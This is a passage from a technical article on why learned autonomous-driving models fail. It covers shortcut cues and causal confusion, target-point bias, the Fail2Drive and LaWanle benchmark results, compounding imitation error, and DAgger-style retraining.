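Reused locations can raise scores as well. *PlanT 2.0* describes a learned planner of the same name that gets object positions directly from the simulator and uses no cameras. On 20 long routes in CARLA's Town13, it had a normalised driving score of 28.6 after training on data that included the town, and 13.4 after training without it. Town13 made up almost 40 percent of the original data, so the second model also learned from less varied data, and the difference can't be attributed entirely to familiarity with the town.

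Sometimes the real reason for an action is missing from the model's input. The rule-based experts that many CARLA models imitate can brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. The model's cameras show only the van, so the van is the best available predictor of braking. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) rewrote such an expert so that it ignores road users outside the model's camera view, drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and keeps larger safety margins.

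### Copying the car's own past motion

A car's recent motion predicts its next motion very well. Suppose a driver starts or stops braking 60 times in a ten-minute recording with ten frames per second. A program that repeats the action from the previous frame would be right in 5,940 of the 6,000 frames, or 99 percent, but it would never brake if it drove a car and began with the brake off.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and treats it as a widespread form of causal confusion, in which an imitating model relies on something that accompanies the expert's action as if it caused that action. Here the model relies on the previous action, which it can infer from past images, past positions or the current speed even when the action isn't an explicit input.

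A typical symptom is that extra information improves a model's predictions but makes its driving worse. De Haan and colleagues demonstrated this in the video game Pong by printing the previous action in a corner of the image. The network given this hint predicted the expert's held-out moves better than an identical network without it, but scored fewer points when it played. De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks to drive in the game Grand Theft Auto V. The networks were identical except that one also received the car's past positions.

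| Measurement | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts vary widely around these averages, so the difference in collisions would be weak evidence by itself. But the network that looked worse on recordings did better on all three driving measurements.

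In principle, a developer can find the true causes by experiment. De Haan and colleagues trained one network with random subsets of its inputs switched off, then let it act with different subsets and kept whichever earned the highest reward. This method is hard to apply to a real car because *n* inputs have 2ⁿ subsets, and a camera image isn't divided into separate inputs such as "pedestrian" and "brake light".

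A simpler remedy is to withhold the suspicious input. The developers of PlanT 2.0 tried giving it the car's speed, but left it out after finding that the harm from causal confusion outweighed the benefit of the extra information. The model seems to use the speed limit as a substitute. When they raised the limit from 50 to 100 and then 120 km/h in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. *PlanT 2.0* suggests that the model associates a high speed limit with a high speed, and so with a long braking distance. As a result, a car already moving slowly could stop braking or even accelerate.

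PlanT 2.0 also uses the angle of its own car as a cue that the road is clear. In training, the expert pulled out to pass an obstacle only when there was no oncoming traffic, so the lane ahead was always free when the car was at an angle. The developers manually rotated the car in four scenes where oncoming traffic made overtaking unsafe. Once the angle reached 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed. The angle resulted from the expert's decision to overtake, just as the dashboard light resulted from braking, but the model uses it as a cue to continue.

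Drivers on real roads also mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so recordings of human driving reward copying the previous action at least as much as simulated recordings do. NAVSIM filters out trivial scenes, which removes the easiest points for a model that copies, but a model may still brake for the wrong reason in the scenes that remain.

### Steering towards the navigation target

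Models in CARLA usually receive their route as a sparse series of coordinates called target points. These are meant to tell the model where to turn. But the expert always drives towards them during training, so a model can predict much of the path by drawing a line to the next one, a shortcut called target-point bias.

The bias can be useful, which makes it harder to notice. *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* (Jaeger, 2023) found that models given target points learn a shortcut that helps them recover from steering errors. A car that has drifted to one side steers towards the next target point, which brings it back to the route.

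Nguyen and colleagues studied how TransFuser++, an end-to-end model that combines camera and lidar data, behaves when its target point gives poor guidance. If the point lay far away or behind the car, as it can in a roundabout, the planned path became incoherent. If the point lay in the next lane, the car steered hard towards it and ignored vehicles and obstacles in between. It did the same when the point lay inside an obstacle. These failures occurred in clear weather, on open roads and in light traffic, so poor visibility can't explain them.

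Nguyen and colleagues identify two causes. A single target point doesn't specify a manoeuvre with several steps, such as a lane change followed by a turn, so the car defaults to driving straight at the point. The point also enters the network very late. A large network first combines the camera and lidar data, then a much smaller one starts from the target point and adjusts the path. At that stage, the coordinates strongly influence the path, but the network has little opportunity to combine them with information about the surroundings. TransFuser++ computes the car's speed separately, without the target point. During training, steering and speed always matched because the car was on its route. Away from the route, the car can steer sharply towards the point at a speed suited to ordinary driving.

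The researchers made three changes in turn and trained three copies of the model after each. The scores are average driving scores. Longest6 has 36 routes of about two kilometres, which give the model more time to make errors than Bench2Drive's short routes.

| Version of the model | Longest6 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert's data | 22.51 | 83.56 |
| Data from the more cautious expert | 34.05 | 84.94 |
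| Target point enters the main network, small network removed | 40.70 | 87.26 |
| Previous, current and next target points | 42.13 | 89.29 |

The last gain on Longest6 is smaller than the variation between copies, but the steady rise on Bench2Drive supports the diagnosis. Most kinds of violation became less frequent, but the car deviated from the route more often because, without the shortcut, it no longer snapped back to the next point after drifting away. This difficulty with recovery is part of the wider problem of compounding error.

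The revised model, trained on more data, appears to be the one that Sahu and colleagues call LEAD, which did very badly in their tests. Weakening one shortcut is not enough to produce a model that can handle unfamiliar work zones.

### Tying a manoeuvre to a familiar object

PlanT 2.0 makes it easy to study how a driving model reacts to objects, because a tester can move or delete an object in its input without editing an image. Its developers started with the standard construction site, which the model handles well. When they moved the site to the opposite lane or beside the road, the model still planned to swerve around it. When they deleted the cones but left the large warning sign in the lane, the model planned to drive straight into the sign.

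PlanT 2.0 had also partly memorised the manoeuvre itself. The expert changes lanes along nearly the same curve each time, and the model reproduces that curve. When the car was closer to the obstacle than usual, the model should have planned a steeper turn, but its path led into the obstacle.

A fixed scenario can teach a model to react before a hazard develops. In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. The arrangement of parked cars is distinctive, so PlanT 2.0 slows down before the car moves. CARLA times the car's move according to the ego vehicle's speed, so the early braking makes the car pull out later. The ego vehicle ends up closer to the car than it ever was in training. At a distance of less than six metres, the model plans to drive at 36 km/h, and the two vehicles collide.

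Other failures in *PlanT 2.0* have different causes. The expert passes so close to obstacles that a small error by the model causes a collision, and the training data contains no collisions, so after a crash the model often accelerates and hits something else. *PlanT 2.0* also cautions that some of these failures may be specific to CARLA or to this expert. Real cars encounter far more kinds of roadworks than CARLA contains, which should make it harder for a model to associate a lane change with one set of cones, though rare layouts could still cause the same problem.

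### Fail2Drive: matched routes with one change

Most of these edits tested what PlanT 2.0 would plan at a single moment. Gerstenecker and colleagues published Fail2Drive in April 2026 to measure such failures while models drive, including models that use cameras. Its 200 routes in Town13 average 219 metres and form 100 pairs, each with a standard route and an altered one. The altered routes include 17 new scenario classes. The rules forbid training on the new scenarios or their objects.

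They tested seven learned models, each with three random seeds for the simulation. The table gives success rates.

| Model | Standard routes | Altered routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
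| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

*BLUE* (2026) calculates the relative change by subtracting the standard result from the altered result and dividing by the standard result. For SimLingo this is (55.0 − 79.3) / 79.3 = −0.306, a drop of 30.6 percent, which means it fails on about 24 more routes out of 100. The average relative drop for the seven learned models is 22.8 percent, or 15 percentage points.

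SimLingo's driving score falls by only 13.2 percent on the altered routes, from 82.6 to 71.7, because a car that hits something and then finishes the route keeps at least half its points. The ranking also changes, with TransFuser++ beating PlanT 2.0, the best learned model on the standard routes.

Gerstenecker and colleagues looked more closely at the four models that did well on standard routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. They combined driving score (DS) and success rate (SR) in a harmonic mean, 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR), which is low if either is low. The changes below are averages over the four models.

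| What the altered route tests | Example | Change in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar behaviour | Stopping at a fully blocked road | −53.6% |
| Driving around unfamiliar obstacles | A construction site without cones | −33.6% |
| Slowing for something that looks unfamiliar | A deer crossing in place of a pedestrian | −7.2% |
| Ignoring irrelevant objects | A construction site beside the road | −4.4% |

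The construction sites provide the clearest evidence of memorised cues. PlanT 2.0 has a combined score of 100 with the standard site and 0 when only the cones are missing, although the simulator gives it the true position of the warning sign. TransFuser++ depends on the warning sign instead, and its score falls from 33.15 to 0 when the sign is missing. In the same test, the score of SimLingo, which has no lidar, falls only from 75.74 to 56.12. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that TransFuser++ has overfitted to the lidar pattern of the standard site. Their explanation is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways, and TransFuser++ already failed most of the time with the sign in place.

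All four models do badly with obstacles that CARLA's standard scenarios never place in the road. SimLingo, HiP-AD and PlanT 2.0 have combined scores between 11 and 12, and TransFuser++ has 22.78. Many of these obstacles come from the same source as the standard ones, so an unusual graphic style probably doesn't explain the low scores. In one example, the obstacle is plainly visible in TransFuser++'s lidar data, but the model doesn't mark it as an object.

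A driving model may not react to an obstacle it has detected. On a road blocked by large vehicles, TransFuser++ correctly detects a vehicle ahead but still plans to drive at full speed. Its combined score on blocked roads falls by 26.7 percent, the smallest loss of the four models. PlanT 2.0's score falls by 69.5 percent, even though it is given the true positions of the objects.

When a wall blocks the road, all four models' scores fall from around 100 to 0. In four of the five cases, the wall carries a large photograph of a road. SimLingo adjusts its path to the road in the picture and even identifies a vehicle in it. But the illusion can't explain every failure. In the fifth case the wall shows only bricks, and the combined score of 0 means that no model passed there either. The photograph also can't explain PlanT 2.0's failures, because that model doesn't receive images.

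SimLingo's collisions with pedestrians in its lane also fit this pattern. Its combined score falls from 98.50 to 19.68. The model slows down, but its text output often mentions a car or cyclist that isn't there. It seems to have learned to follow vehicles but not pedestrians.

### How much of the drop comes from memorisation

The rule-based expert's 95.3 percent success rate shows that nearly all the altered routes have a safe solution, at least for a driver that knows every object's position. It does not show that the expert generalises, because its developers wrote rules for the new scenarios.

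PlanT 2.0 also receives true object positions, yet it passes just 58 percent of the altered routes, which helps to rule out perception as the only problem. Its input omits some details, such as roadside fences, but most of its gap to the expert must come from how it uses the information it receives.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because the pairs differ in how closely they match. A construction site without cones is paired with a standard construction site, and the correct manoeuvre is similar in both. Routes with a blocked road, a wall or a group of pedestrians in the lane are paired with ordinary drives that have no special event. These altered routes are both unfamiliar and more difficult, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. This problem doesn't affect the cone test, but the average loss of 53.6 percent for unfamiliar behaviour includes the affected pairs,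 so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to memorisation. The results for single classes are also uncertain, because the 100 altered routes are spread over 17 classes, or about six routes per class.

The models also generalise to some extent. On average, they lose little performance when a familiar object only looks different. Stickers, snow or damage on stop signs do not affect three of the four models. The fourth, SimLingo, goes from stop-sign violations in 6 percent of scenarios to 33 percent, but it still recognises the signs, and CARLA penalises it for stopping too far from the line. When animals cross the road, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD react better to those with long, visible legs, such as deer and zebras, than to pigs or crocodiles. This suggests that their concept of a road user extends beyond CARLA's pedestrians but still depends on shape.

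Irrelevant objects cause little trouble on average. Most models drive past a crowd on the pavement or a construction site beside the road. The exception is PlanT 2.0, which swerves around a site that isn't in its way and around a single mailbox positioned like a cone on the centre line. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 both drive about 10 percent more slowly on routes with such objects.

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested research models, most of which learned from a limited set of CARLA scenarios, and do not claim that the percentages apply to real roads. A commercial system would have a different training history. Much of the evidence on shortcuts also comes from a few connected researchers. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz wrote both Fail2Drive and *PlanT 2.0*, and Geiger is also an author of *LEAD*. De Haan and colleagues' results come from outside this group and this simulator, so causal confusion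 doesn't look like an artefact of CARLA, but the evidence for reliance on particular objects is narrower.

### Reducing the reliance on shortcuts

One approach adds software around the trained model without changing the model itself. In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that can take over speed or steering for a particular task. To pass an obstruction, for example, it calculates a path from the obstacle's size and the free space on the road, so it doesn't need to recognise a standard arrangement of cones. The system raised SimLingo's driving score from 22 to 47 on Longest6, a benchmark they kept out of development.

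The Longest6 result is good evidence that the added software helps, but Longest6 lacks the unfamiliar obstacles of Fail2Drive. Huang and colleagues used records from Fail2Drive to develop the final version of the system, so a high Fail2Drive score for that version would show that they had fixed known failures, but not how the system handles new ones.

KE:SAI, a research organisation that includes several authors of *LEAD*, instead tries to prevent shortcuts during training. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), published in November, releases the code, data and weights for a small camera-only model. The model receives the current image, an image from one second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. KE:SAI regards the speed and the target points as the two inputs most likely to become shortcuts, and adds them in stages:

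1. In pretraining, the network learns to detect objects and map the road. It receives neither the speed nor any target points.
2. In midtraining, a planner joins the network and receives the speed. It learns to drive without target points, so at a fork it has to find a possible path from the scene.
3. In posttraining, the planner also receives target points, while the rest of the network stays fixed.

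Even in the last stage, training removes each of the three target points with a probability of 91 percent, so about three quarters of the examples (0.91³ ≈ 0.75) contain none. The planner can use a target point to choose between two roads, but it can't depend on having one.

Driving without target points is difficult at forks, where human drivers in the recordings go both ways. A planner that minimises the average distance to their paths will aim between the two roads. KE:SAI avoids this by using flow matching, which lets the planner learn both options and follow one when it drives. Alpamayo-R1 also uses flow matching to generate paths.

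The recipe addresses copying less directly. The network learns perception before it receives the speed, and the earlier image shows how the surroundings are moving, so the planner does not have to assume the car will keep its current speed. But the planner receives the speed throughout its own training. Two images taken a second apart also reveal the car's own motion, the kind of history that made driving worse in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. KE:SAI reports that the second image helps in this recipe, so extra history need not be harmful if the network learns to interpret the scene first.

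In the most direct test of the recipe, KE:SAI found that training the planner first without target points and then with them worked better than providing them from the start, using the same amount of computing. The finished model trains in less than a day on one machine with eight H100 processors. KE:SAI reports that, on six benchmarks, the model performs about as well as the best published models trained under similar conditions, and that it outperforms NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 on AlpaSim. KE:SAI's model learned from about 1,800 hours of driving, compared with 80,000 for Alpamayo 1.

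Another explanation for the AlpaSim result is that the model had some prior exposure to the simulator's images, since about seven of those 1,800 hours came from AlpaSim's own training scenes. KE:SAI also helps to organise the AlpaSim challenge, according to KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), although anyone can repeat the comparison with the released model.

Good benchmark scores suggest that the training order helps, but they don't measure how much the model still relies on either cue. A tester could check by moving a target point off the road or feeding the model a false speed while keeping the images unchanged. If the planned path followed the misplaced point, or the false speed made the car brake later for the same obstacle, the model would still be relying on that cue.

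## Small deviations from the human path

Even a model that relies on the right cues makes small steering errors. Each error changes what its cameras show next, so the model soon has to plan from positions that no human driver in its training data was in. A test built on recorded driving never puts the model in those positions, because the next frame always shows the view from the human driver's path, however the model steered.

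### What a recording leaves out

Gao and colleagues point out in *LaWanle* that both versions of NAVSIM test models in the same kind of states that imitation learning trains on. Keeping the test recordings out of training doesn't change this, since competent drivers produced both the training and test recordings.

NAVSIM's test set contains 2,406 scenes in which the human driver turns by at least 30 degrees within four seconds. In about half of them, the driver has already done the difficult part by starting the turn before the first frame. The models that Gao and colleagues tested almost always continue these turns, even without a route. The navigation command gives the direction of the turn in 97 percent of the scenes, because NAVSIM derives it from where the driver went next. A plan that wrongly goes straight at the start of a turn scores almost as well as one that turns, because the car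 rarely leaves the drivable area within four seconds.

### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of imitation errors can grow with the square of the length of a drive. Suppose a drive has *T* steps, and each step costs between 0 (good) and 1 (bad). In the states that the expert reaches, the model chooses a different action from the expert with an average probability of *ε* per step. The bound follows in three steps:

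1. Until its first mistake, the model has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a state that the expert reaches. Its error rate there is *ε* on average.
2. The chance of at least one mistake in the whole drive is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is *Tε*.
3. After a mistake, the car may be in a state that the training data does not cover, so the error rate *ε* no longer applies. In the worst case every step costs 1, which adds at most *T*.

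extra cost ≤ *Tε* × *T* = *T*²*ε*

A ten-second drive with ten decisions per second has *T* = 100 steps. If *ε* = 0.001, the bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10 bad steps per drive on average. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and the first one ruins the rest of the drive, the exact average is the sum of 1 − 0.999ᵗ over all steps *t*, or 4.9. For a 20-second drive, the bound rises to 40 and the exact average to 18.8. Doubling the length almost quadruples the average number of bad steps, although a test on recorded states would measure an error rate of 0.1 percent for both drives.

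A better bound is possible if the model is accurate in the states it reaches by itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove it by imagining that the expert takes over partway through the drive. Compare a drive in which the model hands over after step *t* with one in which it hands over a step earlier. The two differ only in the action at step *t*, and the expert deals with the consequences in both. That action matters only if the model disagrees with the expert, and it then costs at most some amount *u*. Adding up these comparisons for all *T* steps turns a drive by the expert into a drive by the model:

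extra cost ≤ *uTε*

Here *ε* is the error rate in the states the model itself reaches. If the expert needs at most five bad steps to recover from any single mistake, then *u* = 5 and the bound in the example is 0.5 bad steps for the ten-second drive and 1 for the longer one. If a single mistake can be fatal, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the advantage disappears.

### Training on the model's own states

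Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to make a model accurate in the states it reaches when it drives. The expert drives first, and the model learns from the recording. Then the model drives while the expert labels each state the model reaches with the action they would have taken. The model trains again on these examples and all the earlier ones, and the process repeats.

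After a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*, at least one of the resulting models satisfies the bound *uTε* plus a constant. Here *ε* is the lowest average error that any model of the same type could achieve on the collected states. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which the linear controllers in the experiments had but deep networks generally do not. It also requires an expert who can say what to do in any state the model gets into.

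Ross and colleagues tested the method in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. They trained a linear controller to steer using images from a human's laps. Training on more human laps did not reduce how often the kart fell off, because the laps were similar and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that training on recordings alone can also keep total error growing in proportion to *T* rather than *T*². This proof requires an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, a single policy for all time steps, and a logarithmic loss. It also assumes that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the expert exactly.

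Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, argue that such results apply better to choices from a fixed list, such as words or chess moves, than to steering angles. A learned steering angle will almost never equal the expert's exactly, so counting exact matches is not useful. They prove that the error of a smooth, deterministic model can grow exponentially with *T*, even in systems where a disturbance dies out by itself. More varied expert data can prevent this, and in their simulations, carrying out several planned actions before planning again also helped. Their proof concerns specially constructed worst cases. Foster and colleagues found in an experiment that longer tasks did not make imitation worse for a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions.

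None of these results predicts how often a particular car will crash. Experiments are needed to determine whether small driving errors fade, accumulate or grow out of control.

### LaWanle: 269 ordinary turns

Gao and colleagues published such an experiment in November 2026. Their test set, LaWanle, contains every suitable left or right turn of about 90 degrees from three closed-loop benchmarks: 99 from HUGSIM, 57 from AlpaSim and 113 from Odyssey. A human driver completed each turn in the original recording.

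A turn runs from 20 metres before the junction to 5 metres past it. The car fails if it leaves the road, causes a collision, doesn't take the turn, stalls, or never reaches the junction. It can cross lane markings or run a red light and still pass. If another vehicle causes a collision, the turn counts as neither a pass nor a failure.

The six released models differ in design. UniAD, DrivoR, WA-JEPA and py123d_garage appeared earlier in the benchmark comparisons, Alpamayo 1.5 is a later version of Alpamayo-R1, and AutoVLA is another VLA. The table shows the percentage of turns each model passed. An asterisk marks a benchmark on which the model's developers trained it or reported results.

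| Driver | NAVSIM score, second version | AlpaSim turns | Odyssey turns | HUGSIM turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | – | 4.3 | 9.2 | 57.1 |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 41.9 |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13.2 | 37.8 | 54.3* |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 8.9 | 33.3 | 68.1* |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | 66.0* | 28.2 | 41.9 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 54.2* | 40.6 | 51.3 |
| Recorded human | 94.5 | 100 | 89.4 | 88.0 |

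The average over the six models and three benchmarks is 36 percent. For the four models with a score on the second version of NAVSIM, Gao and colleagues also checked the plans in the 2,406 turning scenes. A plan succeeded if it turned the car in the same direction as the human and at least half as far, without causing a collision, leaving the road, driving against traffic or running a red light. The four models' plans succeeded in 86 to 95 percent of these scenes, but the models passed 9 to 68 percent of the turns in closed loop.

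The stricter rule applies to NAVSIM, so the choice of rule can't explain the gap. But the tasks differ, because a four-second plan may cover only part of a turn and the junctions are not the same. Odyssey is the closest comparison because its scenes, like NAVSIM's, come from nuPlan. The four models' pass rates on Odyssey ranged from 13 to 41 percent.

Most failures involve no other vehicle. Leaving the road accounts for 38 to 48 percent of the failed turns, depending on the benchmark, and at-fault collisions with vehicles account for about a tenth. Some models fail mainly on turns. DrivoR, WA-JEPA and py123d_garage complete 87 to 91 percent of the straight stretches on Odyssey that are as long as a typical turn. UniAD and AutoVLA complete only 54 and 67 percent of them, so they also often fail on straight roads.

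A failure at one junction can also prevent a model from reaching the next. On Odyssey, the six models never reached 16 to 40 percent of the turns, and these count as failures in the table. Counting only the turns each model reached raises the best success rate to 48 percent.

### Turns that the models never begin

WA-JEPA and DrivoR often drive straight on when they should turn, in both cases because of what the training recordings contain. WA-JEPA largely ignores its navigation command. At T-junctions in HUGSIM, changing the command from left to right moved the end of its plan by less than one degree. The model could learn to predict turns with little use of the command, because the images and the car's motion in the training data nearly always showed which way the driver was going. On NAVSIM, it still followed the human's turn in 279 of 300 test scenes after Gao and colleagues changed the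 command to "straight". At a closed-loop junction where the road also continues ahead, the images don't show which way the car should go, and the model follows the road.

DrivoR uses the command mainly at low speed. Human drivers slow down before they turn, so in the recordings the car is usually moving slowly when the command is to turn. DrivoR reaches the HUGSIM junctions it misses at a median of 8.6 metres per second (31 km/h), where the command hardly affects its plan. Gao and colleagues reran 110 missed turns with the speed reported to the model lowered to 2 metres per second. It then turned in 63 of them and passed 33. When they instead raised the reported speed by the same amount, it passed only one.

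NAVSIM also barely detects the effect of missing route input. A version of py123d_garage without this input scores within half a point of the normal version on NAVSIM, but in closed loop it passes 7, 19 and 29 percentage points fewer turns on AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, respectively.

### Why the HUGSIM score hid the problem

HUGSIM came out before AlpaSim and Odyssey, and researchers have published many closed-loop results on it. But its overall score depends mostly on the scripted traffic, which appears in 81 percent of the scenarios. A replay of the recorded human drive, which cannot react to this traffic, scores 0.88 without it and 0.15 with it.

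Many drives therefore end in a collision before the car reaches the turn. Depending on the model, a collision or another failure ends the full drive before 38 to 53 percent of the 99 turns. WA-JEPA and py123d_garage have almost the same HUGSIM score, 0.461 and 0.457, but WA-JEPA passes 68 percent of the turns and py123d_garage passes 51 percent. Published papers report the overall score, and sometimes scores by difficulty or source dataset, but not scores by manoeuvre.

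### The same turn from eight starts

To find out why a model fails a turn, Gao and colleagues ran it from eight slightly different starts shortly before each HUGSIM junction. The first start is on the human's path, 25 metres before the junction. Six others alter that start by shifting the car half a metre to either side, rotating it 3 degrees either way, or raising or lowering its speed by 1 metre per second. The eighth is 40 metres before the junction. Repeating a run gave the same result, so random variation in the simulator does not explain the differences between starts.

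Most models passed from some starts and failed from others on 23 to 41 percent of the turns, and AutoVLA did so on 69 percent. The initial offset did not determine the outcome in any simple way. The models had largely corrected differences in heading and speed by the time they were 10 metres from the junction. At that point, the car's heading in four in five runs was within 2 degrees of its heading in the runs that went on to pass, yet two in five of these runs failed.

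Failing and passing drives diverge inside the junction. Gao and colleagues paired each failing start with a passing start of the same turn and compared how far each car's heading was from the human's. Before the junction, the failing car's heading was further off in 42 to 63 percent of the pairs, which is close to chance. Five metres past the entry, it was further off in 82 percent.

For some models, the cars' approaches to the junction differed. AutoVLA's cars were often a metre apart well before the junction, and for UniAD the distance from the human's path at the entry partly predicted failure. The heading difference could also be an early sign of a failure that has another cause. Testing whether it causes the failure requires changing the heading deliberately.

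### Rotating the car and correcting the plan

Gao and colleagues chose turns that a model had passed and reran them, disturbing the car as it entered the junction. They tested py123d_garage, WA-JEPA and their own model, retrained from Openpilot. As a control, they moved the car 5 centimetres sideways. An "empty" intervention, which changed nothing, reproduced the original drive exactly. The table shows how many of these turns the models failed after the disturbance.

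| Change at the junction entry | py123d_garage, AlpaSim | Retrained Openpilot, AlpaSim | WA-JEPA, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm sideways | 0 of 34 | 1 of 54 | 0 of 88 |
| 2° towards the inside of the turn | 1 of 17 | 1 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| 4° towards the inside | 3 of 17 | 5 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| 6° towards the inside | 4 of 17 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| 4° towards the outside | 0 of 17 | 0 of 26 | 14 of 44 |

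A rotation of 4 degrees makes two of the models fail about a fifth of the turns and WA-JEPA fail a third, but only when the rotation is to one side. That side differs between models, so no single mechanism explains the failures. Before running the tests, the researchers set a criterion based on rotation towards the inside of the turn. Their own model met it and WA-JEPA did not, so WA-JEPA's 14 failures on the other side are weaker evidence than they appear.

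The control shows that not every small disturbance makes the car fail a turn. It doesn't show that heading matters more than position, because the heading error and the sideways shift differ in size. A car that keeps a heading error of 4 degrees for 15 metres ends up about a metre off its line, 20 times the sideways shift in the control.

A more natural disturbance gave similar results. Inside the junction, Gao and colleagues replaced the model's plan for half a second with one that led 1.8 metres too far towards the inside of the turn, then returned control to the model. This offset was about the size of py123d_garage's own errors. The disturbance rotated the car by 3 to 6 degrees and moved it by at most 10 centimetres. After it, py123d_garage failed 6 of 16 turns and the retrained model failed 11 of 27.

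The second experiment did the reverse, on turns that had failed. At each moment, a program measured how far the car's heading differed from the human's at that point in the turn and rotated the model's plan by that angle to compensate. The median correction was only 0.7 degrees on AlpaSim and 1.8 degrees on Odyssey. In the control, the program rotated the plan by the same angle but chose the direction at random.

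| Failed turns that the car then completed | Correct direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| py123d_garage, AlpaSim | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Retrained Openpilot, AlpaSim | 9 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Three models, Odyssey turns that ran wide | 20 of 42 | 1 of 42 |

Overall, the correction rescued 36 of 71 turns, while the control rescued 3. Also correcting the sideways position rescued no additional turns. So the plans in the rescued turns needed a rotation of about a degree in the right direction. No real car could use this method, because it requires the human's path through the junction. The method also doesn't identify what in the network makes the plan insufficient.

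Slow reactions do not seem to be the cause. Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4 degrees, then withheld the model's next few plans so that the car followed its earlier path, rotated by the same angle. Withholding the plans made almost no additional turns fail, and some turns that had failed now passed.

These results fit the theory of compounding error in one respect. When py123d_garage planned from the human's positions inside AlpaSim junctions, 2 to 3 percent of its plans strayed more than a metre from the human's path after two seconds. The rate was 12 percent, from only 69 plans, when it planned from positions it had reached by itself. In Ross and Bagnell's terms, *ε* was several times larger in the model's own states. But in failing turns, the car was typically only 0.2 to 0.5 metres from the human's path when the model made its first bad plan, closer than the cars in successful turns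 usually were. A test that covered only large deviations would therefore miss these failures.

### Could the simulators be responsible?

The reconstructed images might cause the bad plans. Gao and colleagues tested py123d_garage on both real and reconstructed images from the human driver's positions in 14 AlpaSim turns. Of the 182 plans for each image type, four were wrong for one type and five for the other. This is good evidence against the images as the cause, but only for one model on one simulator, and only at positions on the recorded path, where reconstruction works best. The deviations at the first bad plan were small, which makes large image errors a less likely cause, but no real images exist for comparison at positions where there was never a camera. Three models also did well on Odyssey's straight roads, which is evidence against a general problem with its images.

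Familiarity with the benchmark has a much larger effect. Five models, including the retrained one, have a "home" benchmark on which their developers trained them or reported results. They pass an average of 64 percent of the turns there, compared with 36 percent on the other two benchmarks. On AlpaSim, the three models whose home benchmark it is pass 54 to 76 percent, and the other four pass at most 19 percent. Memorised scenes are unlikely to explain Alpamayo 1.5's advantage, because 46 of its 57 AlpaSim turns come from recordings held out of its training. The other 11 cannot be checked. Developers may instead have chosen designs and settings that suit the simulator.

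The models trained for other setups therefore score low on AlpaSim partly because it is unfamiliar to them. Gao and colleagues tried to give every model camera views and other inputs close to those in its training, but some mismatches remained. UniAD, for example, ran without its usual information about the car's own motion, and adding it raised the model's overall AlpaSim score from 0.119 to 0.213. But unfamiliarity cannot explain the whole gap between the models and the human driver, because no released model passes more than 68 percent of the turns even in the setup it was trained for. On Odyssey, which none of them was trained for, the best passes 41 percent.

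Gao and colleagues tested other explanations on smaller samples:

- Giving the turn command earlier rescued 2 of 20 failed turns for DrivoR and none of 19 for UniAD.
- Planning more often rescued 3 of 12 for py123d_garage, while a meaningless change rescued 4.
- Limiting the entry speed to the human's rescued 5 of 17 for the retrained model, against 1 of 20 for a meaningless change, so excessive speed may play a part.

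The controller that follows the plan also affects the results. When the researchers gave Odyssey a controller like AlpaSim's, their own model failed 6 of 12 turns it had passed before. A production car has a controller tuned to its own model, so these pass rates are not estimates for real junctions. HUGSIM's rates are also imprecise because its 99 turns lie at only 22 places. For example, WA-JEPA's 68 percent has a 95 percent interval from 51 to 83. The limitation of recorded tests still applies to real roads, because a recording of real traffic also contains only the states its driver reached.

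### Teaching a lane-keeping model to turn

If models fail because they rarely train on the states their own driving leads to, DAgger should help, since it adds those states to the training data. Gao and colleagues tested this on Openpilot's lane-keeping model. They left its vision network unchanged and trained about 19 million parameters, 5 percent of the total.

In the first stage, the model learned from recorded human drives, including views from slightly displaced positions. In the second, it drove through 719 AlpaSim training scenes that were separate from the test scenes. A program with access to the map acted as the expert, supplying a path from each state the model reached back to the line the human had followed in the lane. The program labelled only the path, while a set of rules controlled the speed. Collecting this data took about 28 hours on a single graphics processor, and the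 final training took about one hour.

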